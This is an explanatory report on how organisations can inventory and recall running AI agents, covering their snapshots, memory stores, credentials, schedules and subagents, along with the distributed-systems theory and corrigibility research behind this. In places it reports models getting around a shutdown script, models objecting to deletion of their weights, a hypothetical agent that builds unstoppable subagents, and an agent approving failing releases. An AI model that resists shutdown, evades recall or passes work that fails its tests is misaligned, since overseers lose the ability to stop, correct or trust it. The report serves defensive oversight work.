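# Tracking and recalling running AI agents and their stored memory

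## Instances, saved state and what a recall has to reach

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it read files, run programs, send messages and start other agents. It may work for hours or days without human input. Sometimes an organisation has to withdraw an agent, for instance because it followed instructions that an attacker hid in a document or did things its owner had never allowed. In July 2026, OpenAI had to try to withdraw some of its own agents.

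A recall stops every running copy in a defined group of AI agents and makes the group's saved state and access unusable. It calls for an inventory of the running copies and the state, schedules and credentials that belong to each. How to compile this inventory and how complete it can be are unsettled practical questions.

### Why "turn it off" is ambiguous

Turning off most programs means ending a process, the operating system's term for a running program. An agent isn't contained in a single process in the same way. Its language model consists of weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, which do nothing until a computer runs them on some text. A separate program, the harness, sends the model text containing the task, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model returns more text, which may include a request to use a tool. If it does, the harness runs the tool, adds the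 result to the conversation and sends everything back for the next step. The model usually keeps nothing between calls, so only the text connects one step to the next, and anyone who has saved the text can continue from it.

An instance is one running execution of this loop, with its own context (the text the model is working from), tools and task. A subagent is an instance that another instance started to do part of its work. A provider can run thousands of instances from one set of weights at once, for unrelated customers. An instance also has no fixed location. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a single conversation can jump between chips in many parts of the world. Deleting the weights to stop one instance would therefore also stop every other instance that uses them, and unplugging a chip might not stop any instance.

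Arbel and his co-authors, two law professors and a philosopher, illustrate the counting problem with a story set in 2030. A user lets an assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which work alongside models from other companies, and one of the AIs involved uses a defence contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive, some of the participants no longer exist. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or as eighteen, depending on whether one counts models, instances, conversations or swarms. The paper is about legal liability, but the choice of unit matters as much for stopping an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to preserve its models' weights, partly because models sometimes resist shutdown. Arbel and his colleagues argue that this promise will not have the desired effect if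 the goals belong to a conversation or a swarm. Similarly, a recall can destroy something other than what carried the agent's work.

Asking the model does not help much, because what it treats as itself depends at least partly on what its developers taught it. For *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained versions of several models on different accounts of what they are: the weights, the running instance, or the weights together with tools, access and memory. Versions trained on the broadest account objected to the deletion of their parameters in 19 to 70 per cent of responses. In four of the five models, they objected less often than the "weights" versions did.

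Researchers' definitions of an instance also differ. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) defines an instance as a user plus a history of interaction, such as one person's chat session with ChatGPT, so a chat left unused for a month would still count. For a recall, it is more useful to reserve "instance" for what is running and to class the dormant chat as saved state. Recalling an agent then means stopping its running instances and locking away or deleting its saved state.

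The word "checkpoint" is ambiguous because developers use it for both a saved set of weights and the saved state of an unfinished run. Here, "model checkpoint" means the saved weights, and "snapshot" means saved execution state (the conversation, pending steps, files or machine memory) that lets an instance resume where it left off. Deleting a model checkpoint leaves every snapshot in place and does not necessarily end the work. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) distinguishes between information in an agent's weights, its current context and its external memory. It notes that external memory can move to a different model, although the new model may use the information differently.

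### What remains after the process ends

According to Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, the end of a process shows only that the process has terminated, and the agent's authority may have passed into remote tasks, credentials, triggers, queues or an outside provider's systems. They use "carrier" for any object, live or stored, that can preserve, pass on or exercise authority. The table below covers what commonly remains after a process ends, including some items that carry only information.

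| What can remain | Who usually holds it | Can it act by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript (the record of messages and tool calls) | The user's own disk, or the provider of a hosted agent | No. A harness has to feed it to a model again |
| Snapshot | The workflow software, cloud host or sandbox provider | No. Something has to restore it, though recovery software may do so without asking anyone |
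| Memory store (files or a database for use in later sessions) | The organisation that runs the agent, sometimes the provider | No. An instance has to read it |
| Scratch files (working files from a task) | The machine or sandbox where the instance worked | No. An instance has to read them, or something has to run a script among them |
| Scheduled jobs | The operating system's scheduler, a cloud service or the agent's provider | Yes. A job starts a new instance at its set time |
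| Subagents | The same machine, or another provider's | Yes, until they finish or somebody stops them |
| Credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) | A file, a vault or the agent's settings; the issuing service decides whether they still work | No, but anyone who holds one can use it |
| Copies on outside services | Chat services, code repositories, backup systems | Text cannot. A request that the service has already accepted can still take effect |

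Transcripts are often stored in more places than one would guess. Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent, writes a complete record of every session to the user's home directory and copies a subset of it to a separate database. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores transcripts on the user's disk by default, and deleting a background session does not delete its transcript. An administrator who works only from a central console would not find these files. They matter because current software can routinely rebuild a run from such records. *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the design of Anthropic's hosted agent service, states that "nothing in the harness needs to survive a crash".

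Memory stores differ in who can clean them up. The tool in Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the model request file operations, but the customer's application carries them out on storage the customer controls. Docker's *Memory Tool* uses a local database whose default location depends on the name of the agent's configuration, so removing an agent and later setting it up again under the same name on the same machine may restore its old memories. Scratch files persist because nothing deletes them, and a half-finished plan in one is as readable as a note in a memory folder.

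Deliberate deletion can also remove only part of an agent's stored state. Deleting a session in Anthropic's hosted service removes the session's record, events and sandbox, but Anthropic's *Session operations* lists memory stores, credential vaults and the agent's definition among the things that remain. A session there can have the status "idle" while a workflow run is still open, and interrupting the session does not end that run. The provider may also store the schedule that starts an agent. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes scheduled runs and credential vaults on the company's own platform, where a search of the customer's machines would not find them.

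Zhu and Wang observe that revoking an agent's token does not by itself cancel other credentials the agent derived from it, or stop work that a service has already accepted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's session from removing its identity, since a revoked identity may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems. A lease, which is permission that expires at a set time unless renewed, limits how long a forgotten credential stays usable, but only if no surviving process keeps renewing it.

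The agent provider has little control over copies on outside services. Anthropic warns customers of Claude Tag, an agent that works inside the chat service Slack, that deleting the data on Anthropic's side does not remove the messages and files in Slack. Deleting a Slack message also does not remove it from a transcript that already includes it. Working files can remain on the customer's own machines, backups keep copies for a limited period, and switching the product off does not by itself delete any data. A copy may also look different from the original. AAIF's *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, gives the example of a deleted conversation whose contents remain in a summary, an extracted user profile or a cache.

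Researchers have paid much more attention to giving agents lasting state than to removing it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, classified 435 works on the subject. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored state, 66 with forgetting it and 27 with rolling it back. Ding and colleagues do not claim the collection is exhaustive, but a few missing papers would not close the gap.

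### Two ways for the work to survive

AAIF suggests asking whether any stored information exists so that the current run can resume or because it should influence future work. An agent's work can outlast a recall in the same two ways, through saved state that lets a run resume or through stored information that influences later work.

Resumption means continuing a stopped instance's work from its own saved state, which can be a transcript or a snapshot. The resumed instance is close to the original, with the same conversation, the same half-done steps and often the same access. Inherited memory is stored material that one instance wrote and another reads. The second instance may use a different model or belong to a different team, and may receive only a sentence. A search for restarted sessions would not detect inherited memory, because nobody has restarted anything that the recall stopped.

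Developers deliberately design agents to inherit saved state from earlier sessions. When a customer switches on Anthropic's memory tool, the company automatically adds an instruction telling the model to check the memory directory before doing anything else, and to record its progress because its context could vanish at any moment. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that each session leave a progress log for the next one to pick up from. This is sensible for agents that crash or run out of context, but a new session can use the log just as well after a recall. In the hosted version, several agents can use one store at the same time, so an agent that reads the recalled agent's memories may already be running during the recall. The people doing the recall can use the hosted version's audit log, which records which agent and session each memory came from, according to Anthropic's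 *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*.

Copied conversations make the two routes harder to tell apart. In *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, a user can fork an agent from any point in its log. The fork is a new instance that starts with the transcript up to that point. Claude Code has a similar feature, which gives the branch its own session identifier, so searching for the original identifier would not be enough.

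A practical test for a recall is whether the recalled task, plan or authority can still continue, which avoids having to decide whether such a copy is "the same" agent. The task is the work itself, the plan is what the agent had decided to do next, and the authority is its access to other systems. Other instances of the same model that work for other people can keep running, because none of the recalled work continues in them. A transcript can be kept in quarantine, where investigators can study it but no agent can read or resume it, but keeping it in a shared folder where agents could read it would fail the test.

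Some of the test's three parts can hold when others don't. Retiring an agent in *L3M* deletes its permissions, so nothing can run as that agent again, but its memory, including the plan, stays on disk until a separate step removes it.

A recall can also fail by stopping too much. Zhu and Wang describe a remote worker that serves two separate authorisations, only one of which has been withdrawn. Deleting the worker destroys legitimate work, but leaving it unchanged may let it keep acting under the withdrawn authorisation. Whoever orders a recall therefore has to state first what it covers. If the model itself is faulty, the recall may cover every instance on one model checkpoint. If a single instance took in bad instructions, it covers that instance, its subagents, and whatever they wrote that others might read.

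### A worked example: the release checker

Suppose that a software company uses an agent to check each new version of its product before customers can download it. The agent has these parts:

- a main instance, which reads the list of changes and approves or rejects the release
- two subagents, one of which runs the tests while the other looks for known flaws in outside code
- a nightly job, which starts a new instance at 2 a.m. to check and publish whatever is ready
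- a shared memory folder, where instances leave notes for later ones
- a scratch directory with test results and a to-do list
- a token for reading the company's code, which lapses after one hour
- a token for publishing releases, which never expires
- a snapshot of the sandbox (the closed-off environment where the tests run), which the hosting service saved at noon

At 3 p.m. an engineer discovers that the agent has been approving releases that fail their tests. An earlier instance had written in the memory folder that those failures do not matter. The engineer opens the process list on the company's server.

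At best the list shows three of the nine parts, the main instance and the two subagents. It may show only one, since some harnesses run subagents inside their own process, and a subagent on somebody else's server would not appear at all. Even these entries are for the harness. If the company rents its model, the weights are running on the provider's computers. The list does not include the memory folder, the scratch directory, the two tokens, the snapshot or the nightly job, which is only a line in a scheduler's settings until it runs at 2 a.m.

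The agent software's own list of sessions might help, but it can also have gaps. The session picker in Claude Code, for example, leaves out sessions started by a script or through Anthropic's developer kit, and a nightly job would probably start in one of those ways. The company's design documents should mention the job and the folder. They are less reliable on subagents and scratch files, because an agent chooses its tools and hands out subtasks while it runs, as Sharma and Shah (2026) emphasise in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*.

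Suppose the engineer ends all three processes at 3.05 p.m. and does nothing else. The one-hour token expires by about four o'clock, and nothing more happens that day. At 2 a.m. the scheduler starts a new instance, which opens the memory folder, reads the note, ignores the failing tests and publishes the release with the permanent token. The new instance continues the earlier work through inherited memory rather than a restored session, taking the task from the scheduled job, the plan from the note and the authority to publish from the token.

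The agent could resume the next morning if a colleague who has not heard about the recall restores the noon snapshot to finish the interrupted tests. If the snapshot includes a copy of the memory folder, the note would come back even if the engineer had deleted it in the meantime. This is one reason the order of steps in a recall matters. Cancelling the permanent token at 3.05 p.m. would have kept the release from going out overnight, but the 2 a.m. instance would still have approved it.

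## What theory says about counting and stopping a changing set of processes

The release checker ran on one server. Larger organisations run agents on many machines, and instances start and finish during a search for them. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s because any program spread over several machines has it. Their results apply to agents whose machines meet the conditions of the proofs.

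### Why checking machines one by one fails

Suppose a company runs agents on two hosts (machines that run programs). An administrator checks host 1 at 10:00 and host 2 at 10:01. Between the two checks, an instance on host 2 starts a successor on host 1 and exits.

| Time | Host 1 | Host 2 | What the administrator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Empty | First instance running | Host 1 is empty |
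| 10:00:20 | Successor starts | First instance running | |
| 10:00:40 | Successor running | First instance exits | |
| 10:01:00 | Successor running | Empty | Host 2 is empty |

Both observations are correct, yet at least one instance was running the whole time. Long tasks often pass from one session to the next, so this can happen even when the agent isn't trying to hide. A second round of checks would catch the successor unless the task had moved again. Checking more often makes a miss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

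If the administrator checked in the opposite order, they would find the first instance on host 2 at 10:00 and its successor on host 1 at 10:01, and would count two instances when only one was left. Both checks can also miss a request to start an instance while it sits in a queue. If the sender has exited and the receiver has not yet acted on the request, both hosts really are empty.

### Recording a system that keeps moving

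Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) gave a method for recording the state of a whole system while it runs. The paper compares the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. One photograph can't take in the whole scene, the photographers can't all press the shutter at the same instant, and they can't stop the birds from moving. Computer scientists usually call the result a snapshot, but "global record" is clearer here because the result describes a system rather than preserving an agent for later use.

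The method treats the system as a set of processes joined by channels, which are one-way links that carry messages. The processes share no clock and no memory. For an inventory of agents, it makes sense to let each host play the part of a process and to count the instances on it as part of its state, because hosts change less often than instances do. The recording then works like this:

1. Any process can begin. It records its own state and sends a special message, a marker, along each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else on them.
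2. A process that receives a marker for the first time records its own state, records the channel that brought the marker as empty, and sends markers along all its own outgoing channels.
3. A process that receives a marker after recording its state looks at what else came along that channel. It records as "in transit" every message that arrived after it recorded its own state and before the marker.
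4. Once every process has received a marker on every incoming channel, the processes pass on their records, and somebody puts them together.

In the example, host 1 records "no instances" at 10:00 and sends a marker to host 2, which arrives at 10:01. By then the first instance has sent its start request to host 1 and exited, so host 2 also records "no instances" and sends a marker back. Messages on a channel arrive in the order they were sent, so the start request reaches host 1 before this marker, and host 1 records the request as in transit. The global record therefore contains two empty hosts and one start request in transit, from which the administrator can tell that the work is still going on.

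The system was never in the recorded state, with both hosts empty and the request still travelling, because the successor started at 10:00:20 and the first instance did not exit until 10:00:40. The record is still useful because, as Chandy and Lamport prove, the system could have passed from its state at the start of the recording to the recorded state, and from there to its state at the end. The proof reorders events on different processes that did not affect one another, such as the successor's start and the first instance's exit.

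This result matters most for properties that stay true once they become true. If the global record shows such a property, the property holds when the recording ends. If the record does not show it, the property did not hold when the recording began, though it may have become true since. Running is not such a property, because an instance can stop, so an instance's presence in the record does not prove that it is still running.

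These conditions are hard to meet with agents. The set of processes and channels must be finite, markers must be able to reach all of them, and every process must follow the rules. Channels must deliver every message in order and without errors. If a host ignores markers, the recording can't finish, which alerts somebody to the problem. An unknown channel is worse, because the recording finishes and looks complete. If an agent has rented a server that nobody has listed, no marker goes there. If an agent hands over its task through a shared folder, the handover bypasses the channels unless the storage service takes part as a process.

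Chandy and Lamport note that their method can also save a system's state for a later restart. A global record that included every instance's full context would therefore be a new set of restorable snapshots, which the recall team would have to quarantine. An inventory probably needs only identifiers and locations.

### Counting reports back to the start

An organisation that controls how its agents start can track them from the beginning. Dijkstra and Scholten (1979), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, considered work that begins at one point and spreads as machines delegate subtasks to each other. They wanted to detect from the starting point when all the work had finished, without having to know where it had spread.

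Their answer is to use receipts, which they call signals. The receiver of each message, including a request to start a subtask, must eventually return one signal to the sender. Every participant has two counters. C counts the signals it still owes to others, and D counts the signals others still owe to it. Sending a message adds one to the sender's D and to the receiver's C, and returning a signal subtracts one from each.

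A participant may return a signal if C is greater than 1, or if C is exactly 1 and D is 0. So it can acknowledge extra messages at any time, but it must hold its last signal until it has received signals for everything it delegated. It then sends that last signal to the participant that first brought it into the work. The links along which participants joined form a tree rooted at the starting point, and every participant that is still busy belongs to the tree.

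Suppose the release checker worked this way and its test-running subagent had started a helper:

1. The launcher starts the main instance and waits for one signal.
2. The main instance starts two subagents. It owes one signal and waits for two.
3. The test runner starts the helper and then finishes its own tests. It owes one signal and waits for one, so it can't report yet.
4. The helper finishes and signals the test runner, which can now signal the main instance.
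5. The other subagent finishes and signals too. The main instance completes its own work and signals the launcher.

At that point the launcher has detected that all four have finished, although it never had a list of them. The same rule solves the two-host case. At 10:00:40 the first instance could not have reported that it was finished, because its successor had not yet reported back. Its process could still exit, but host 2 would have to keep the counters until the successor's signal arrived.

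Dijkstra and Scholten prove that the starting point gets its last signal within a bounded number of steps after the work ends, and that if the starting point has all its signals, the work has ended. The proofs allow any pattern of delegation, including loops, and a participant may finish and later receive new work.

They also assume that there is a single starting point, that each participant sends a finite number of messages, that an idle participant never starts anything by itself, and that everyone eventually returns the signals due. If a subagent crashes without signalling, the launcher waits forever, but there is no false all-clear. An instance that starts another without counting it does cause a false all-clear, and so does a nightly job, because a scheduler is an idle participant that starts work by itself. Counting also has to begin with the first message, so an organisation can't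 introduce it on the day of a recall for agents already running. It can only confirm that the work has ended, not stop it, whether the work ended by itself or because somebody sent a stop order.

### When "terminated" stays true

Chandy and Lamport call a property stable if it remains true once it becomes true, and termination is one of their main examples. In their model, nothing outside the system can restart it. They point out that a deadlock, in which every process is waiting for another, is not stable if someone breaks it and restarts the computation. They therefore number the phases of a computation, so that "phase 3 has terminated" remains true whatever happens in phase 4.

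For a recall, that solution leaves out what the engineer wanted to know, which was whether the work could continue. "Monday's run has ended" is still true on Tuesday after a colleague has restored Monday's snapshot, because the restored run counts as a new phase. In the release checker's case, "no instance is running" became true at 3.05 p.m. A perfect global record at 4 p.m. would correctly have shown an empty system, but the statement became false again at 2 a.m.

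A property that would stay true has three conditions: no instance is running, no start request is in transit, and nothing that still exists can start an instance from the recalled agent's saved state or schedule. Checking it requires an inventory of saved state, schedules and queues, and of the people and programs that can use them. The saved state to look for depends on the agent framework. A recall can make the property true by deleting or quarantining the state and cancelling the schedules, but only for copies that somebody knows about. Inherited memory needs a further condition, because reading a recalled agent's notes doesn't restart that agent.

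### Leases and the 16-minute bound

Both algorithms depend on replies, but some machines may not answer a recall. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes how a server can proceed without a reply once enough time has passed. The server held the original of a file, and several computers kept local copies. It gave each computer a lease, a promise for a limited term that nobody would change the file without that computer's approval. If a computer became unreachable, the server could wait for the lease to run out and then make the change, without having to find the computer.

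A server can use this method even if it loses its other records in a crash. Gray and Cheriton suggest that it need only keep a record of the longest term it ever granted and wait that long after the crash. Leases are attractive for agents mainly because an organisation without a complete inventory can still say when the last permission will expire.

Suppose an agent needs a valid lease for every action on an outside system, and each lease lasts 10 minutes. At 3.00 p.m. the issuer stops renewing. In the worst case an instance renewed its lease a moment earlier, so the lease runs until 3.10. Clocks on different machines disagree, and if they can differ by up to 1 minute, a service might still accept the lease at 3.11. If the service accepts an action at that last moment, and an accepted action can take up to 5 minutes, the action ends by 3.16:

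latest end = lease term + clock error + longest accepted action = 10 + 1 + 5 = 16 minutes

The clock allowance covers only the dangerous errors, in which the issuer treats a lease as expired while its holder can still use it. This happens when the issuer's clock runs fast or the holder's clock runs slow. The opposite errors make leases end early, which only leads to extra renewals.

It also matters which machine checks the lease. Gray and Cheriton exclude most Byzantine failures, in which part of the system behaves arbitrarily instead of stopping. If the agent's harness checks the lease, a faulty or altered harness could carry on after the term. The bound no longer depends on the agent's good behaviour if the service that carries out the action checks the lease instead.

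Several kinds of action fall outside the 16 minutes:

- Actions that need no lease. An instance can go on computing and writing files on its own machine, and it can use any password or token that works without one. The release checker's permanent publishing token would have made the bound worthless.
- Accepted actions that take longer than anyone assumed. If a service puts a request in a queue for two hours, the last term in the sum is two hours plus the time the action takes.
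- New work that an accepted action sets off. A job that a service has agreed to run at 2 a.m., or a process with credentials of its own, can continue after the original action has ended.
- Actions by other agents. An instance with its own valid lease can read the recalled agent's notes and carry out its plan.

The bound also covers only when the last action ends, and customers may already have downloaded a release that the agent published at 3.12.

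Within these limits, leases solve part of the stability problem. Once the last lease has expired, "no instance of this agent holds a valid lease" stays true for as long as the issuer refuses to grant new ones. A snapshot restored a month later contains only an expired lease. The restored instance can still run and generate text, but it can't act on any system that checks for a valid lease.

Shorter terms tighten the bound but require more renewals. On the traffic that Gray and Cheriton measured, leases of 10 seconds put less than 5 per cent more load on the server than leases that never expired. That figure comes from one file system in the 1980s and would not apply directly to agents. Leases would also make agents less reliable, because all of them stop working if the issuer is out of service for longer than a term.

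### Estimating what no list shows

Before a recall, a company might have two incomplete lists of its instances, one from its agent platform's register and one from its model provider's usage records. The company can use the overlap between them to estimate roughly how many instances are on neither list. Biologists use the same method to count wild animals, and Roos (2026), in *Capture-Recapture Basics*, traces it to C.G.J. Petersen in 1896 and Frederick Lincoln in 1930.

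Let n1 and n2 be the lengths of the lists, m the number of entries that they share, and N the unknown total. The share of the second list that also appears on the first is m / n2. If the lists are independent, so that being on one makes an instance neither more nor less likely to be on the other, this should be about the same as the first list's share of all instances, n1 / N. Setting the two equal gives

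N = n1 × n2 / m

If two lists of 120 and 90 instances share 80 entries, the estimated total is N = 120 × 90 / 80 = 135. The lists together contain 120 + 90 − 80 = 130 different instances, so about 5 are on neither list.

The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, and its estimate can be too low when they are not. If the company has 200 instances, and the first list covers 60 per cent of them and the second 45 per cent, independent lists would share about 54 entries and the formula would correctly give 200. But many instances might run on employees' laptops under personal accounts, where neither the platform nor the company's provider account can detect them. The remaining instances are easier to detect and tend to appear on both lists. If this raises the overlap from 54 to 80, the estimate falls to 135. The two lists together contain 130 instances, so the company would think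 it is missing 5 when it is missing 70.

In the extreme case, the second list is a copy of the first, so the overlap is complete and the estimate of unseen instances is zero, however many there are. For the same reason, two lists that draw on one login system offer little reassurance that the count is complete. An instance that leaves no trace in either source doesn't affect n1, n2 or m, so no calculation with those three numbers can reveal it.

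Missed matches have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. In *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000) studied this problem in lists of people with diabetes, where wrong or mistyped details hide the fact that two entries are the same person. The same mistake can happen with agents, because one system may record a session identifier and another a machine identifier. If the company missed 8 of the 80 true matches, m would be 72 and the estimate of N would be 150.

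The formula also assumes that the population does not change between the lists, which is unrealistic for instances that last only minutes. Comparing lists for the same short period helps, as does counting longer-lived things such as agent configurations or scheduled jobs. Whoever compares the lists should first remove entries for instances that have ended.

A third list allows statisticians to model some of the dependence between lists. In *Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection*, Wesson and colleagues (2022) simulated five patterns of dependence among three incomplete lists and warn that choosing the wrong model can produce incorrect and even implausible totals. Even a good estimate doesn't identify the instances. It can give a recall team a reason to keep searching, but the team still has to find each instance to stop it, and an estimate of zero does not justify ending the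 search.

### Agents that keep their successors stoppable

The methods described so far work from outside the processes, and most assume that the processes cooperate. Researchers have separately studied whether designers could build that cooperation into the agent. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must not deceive them, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report the damage. It must also preserve their ability to shut the system down as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself, so it may create other agents only if they are corrigible too.

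Such an agent would satisfy many of the assumptions that the outside methods depend on. It would not start a subagent beyond the reach of a stop order, so stopping could work even for unlisted instances. It would also have no reason to evade markers or skip a signal. But the condition would not cover everything a recall has to reach, because memory files are not agents and the agent's design does not control whether a person restores a snapshot.

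Soares and colleagues could not find a design that met all their conditions, and the condition on successors defeated their main candidate. They describe an agent by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. One function, U_N, rewards normal work. Another, U_S, rewards shutting down after someone presses the shutdown button. If pressing the button would leave the agent worse off, it has a reason to prevent this, and if better off, a reason to bring it about. The candidate, called utility indifference, adds a correction f to remove both incentives. For a first action a:

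- if nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N
- if somebody does, it gets U_S + f(a), where f(a) = E[U_N if not pressed, given a] − E[U_S if pressed, given a]

E is the expected value. The two U_S terms cancel on average, so before the button is pressed, the agent ranks its actions by U_N alone. But only U_S penalised unstoppable subagents.

The paper's example is an agent that writes control software for construction machinery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software without a stop function is worth 101 to the project and software that obeys stop commands is worth 100. After a shutdown order, the first would score −1,000 on U_S and the second 0. The correction for the first is 101 + 1,000 = 1,101, which brings its total after a shutdown back to 101. The total for the second is 100. The agent therefore chooses the software without a stop function because it is worth 1 more, and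 would do so however large the penalty.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) count a system as shut down only when it and any subagents have stopped. They treat the agent's decision to obey as a separate variable, so an agent can obey an order and still fail to shut down because of subagents it created earlier. They report that a later proposal, causal indifference, does give agents a reason to avoid creating unstoppable subagents. It evaluates the agent's plans as if someone outside had set the instruction, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the instruction but still prepares to follow it. However, it gives the agent no reason to keep its overseer properly informed, which is a serious gap for anyone compiling an inventory.

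Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they would not give anything up to avoid shutdown. He acknowledges that such an agent might create others that resist shutdown. He replies that an exact copy would have the same disposition, and that making a copy that resists but keeps the original's abilities would probably require training, which people could watch for. This reply is persuasive for agents that multiply by copying their weights, but less so for today's agents, which can give the same model new instructions or use another company's model.

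*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim, proving an upper limit on the probability that an agent built to its design acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The design ranks five goals, with deference to humans first and the task last, and weights them so that a lower goal can't outweigh a higher one. The limit rises exponentially with the number of steps, so it offers little assurance about an agent that works for days. The model defines starting a subagent as passing on the same five goals, so the proof covers subagents by assuming what a recall team would most want to check.

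Nayebi also proves that no general method can tell whether an agent will ever misbehave once somebody has altered it. For any computer program, it is possible to build an agent that misbehaves only if the program eventually finishes. A method that worked for every agent could therefore also tell whether any program will ever finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do that. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, but passing that check does not show how an instance will behave if someone resumes it next month.

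Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs many more assumptions and much more evidence. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around a shutdown script in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A request to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, telling three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen eliminated the behaviour. Both experiments tested whether a model lets its own run end. Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the condition on preserving control as a system evolves, so his criticism does not settle whether agents will keep their subagents stoppable.

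Two difficulties from 2015 also remain. One is how much effort an agent should put into keeping its successors stoppable. Without a limit, it could waste its resources repeatedly checking that it can still be shut down. The other is what counts as shutting down. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent on a single computer "suspending itself to disk and then turning off the power". That would satisfy someone who wanted the agent to stop, but it leaves a snapshot from which the work can resume.

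## How stopped agents are resumed in current software

Agents that work for hours sometimes crash, and restarting from the beginning wastes their work. Many agent systems therefore save snapshots during a run so the work can continue from one of them. The same features can also resume an agent that somebody stopped on purpose, because the software often treats a deliberate kill as a crash.

### What current systems save

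Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save agents and restore them. They grouped the systems by recovery boundary, meaning the part of the agent that a restore brings back:

- Five systems restore the state of the agent framework, the code library on which a developer builds a harness. This state includes the conversation, the results so far and the pending steps, but not the files the agent was working on. The five are LangGraph, CrewAI, LlamaIndex Workflows, Google ADK and Microsoft Agent Framework.
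- Four restore the workspace, which usually means the files of one project. They are Hermes, Cline, Gemini CLI and Claude Code.
- Three restore the state of an operating system or virtual machine, including running programs. They are E2B, CRAB and DeltaBox.

The study describes five of the systems in detail.

| System | What a snapshot contains | When the system takes one | Default limit on keeping them | How the work comes back |
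|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | After every round of steps, if the developer turns saving on | None | The run continues from the latest snapshot, or from an earlier one as a replay or new branch |
| CrewAI | Settings, inputs, task progress, outputs and agents' memory | When a task finishes, unless the developer chooses other events | None, but the developer can set a maximum number | The run continues from a chosen snapshot |
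| Hermes | Project files of up to 10 MB each | Before it changes files or runs a command it recognises as destructive, if the user turns saving on | 20 per project and 500 MB in total | The user restores the files, which also removes the latest turn of the conversation |
| Cline | All files in the workspace, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | None | The user restores the files, the task history or both |
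| E2B | Files and memory, including running programs | When the developer's code requests one | None | A new sandbox starts from the snapshot |

Only Hermes limits its snapshots by default. In the other systems, a snapshot from months before a recall may still exist. LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, advises developers to delete old snapshots, but its reasons are speed and storage costs. LangGraph can also keep snapshots only in working memory, so they disappear when the process restarts. That would make a recall easier, but LangChain recommends permanent storage for software in real use.

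When a customer takes a snapshot of an E2B sandbox, the original keeps running. Customers can start many new sandboxes from a single snapshot, each with the same programs and data in memory. According to E2B's *Create snapshot*, snapshots also outlast the original sandbox. An inventory therefore has to list snapshots separately from running sandboxes, because someone can start a dozen sandboxes from one forgotten snapshot.

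On some services, stopping an agent creates a snapshot. Vercel, another cloud host, automatically saves a sandbox's files when somebody stops it, unless the customer has chosen a non-persistent sandbox. Deleting the sandbox does not delete the snapshot, which by default expires 30 days after its last use.

The framework may also have no copy of the saved state to search for. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a test of five agent frameworks, found that AutoGen gives the state to the application that requested it and keeps nothing. The state could then be in any file or database the application's developer chose.

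### How restored state goes wrong

Wu and colleagues also tested whether restored work was still sound. They used 241 command-line tasks from TerminalBench and 106 tasks from AgentBench, which involve operating systems, databases and a simulated household. All five systems in the table ran every task with the model DeepSeek-v4, for a total of 1,735 executions. For each execution, the researchers restored one randomly chosen snapshot with the system's own recovery feature, re-ran the relevant later steps and checked for five kinds of failure.

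| Failure | Example | Executions affected |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot leaves out something the run needs | The agent's state records that a file passed its checks, but the file comes back in an older, unchecked version | 1,166 (67.2%) |
| Parts of the snapshot come from different moments | The conversation dates from after a repair and its test, and the files from before the repair | 489 (28.2%) |
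| The outside world has changed since the snapshot | A list of people who may receive confidential documents includes somebody who has left | 198 (11.4%) |
| The replay takes a different course | A random choice of tests misses a fault that the first choice had found | 1,174 (67.7%) |
| The snapshot has no record of something the agent did later | The agent creates a credential, crashes before recording it and creates another | 40 (2.3%) |

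AI agents did most of the analysis, and a manual check found that 98.7 per cent of the failures they reported were real. The researchers counted a failure if it involved anything that could change the outcome of the task. They also built an attack on each of 30 sampled failures, assuming that the attacker had supplied some of the agent's instructions, and all of the attacks succeeded. The figure of 2.3 per cent is probably too low for agents that make payments or send messages, because few of the test tasks involved either.

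Saving more state helped with some of the failures. E2B had no cases of missing or mismatched state, because it saves files and memory together. All the mismatched snapshots came from Hermes and Cline, where a restore can leave files and conversation at different points. E2B's replays still took a different course in 175 of 347 executions.

A restored agent can keep running after any of these failures with incorrect information about what it has done, which is worse for a recall than a failed restore. The credential example also leaves the inventory incomplete, because after the restore the agent's records include the second credential but not the first, which is still active. A recall team could learn that the first credential exists only from the service that issued it.

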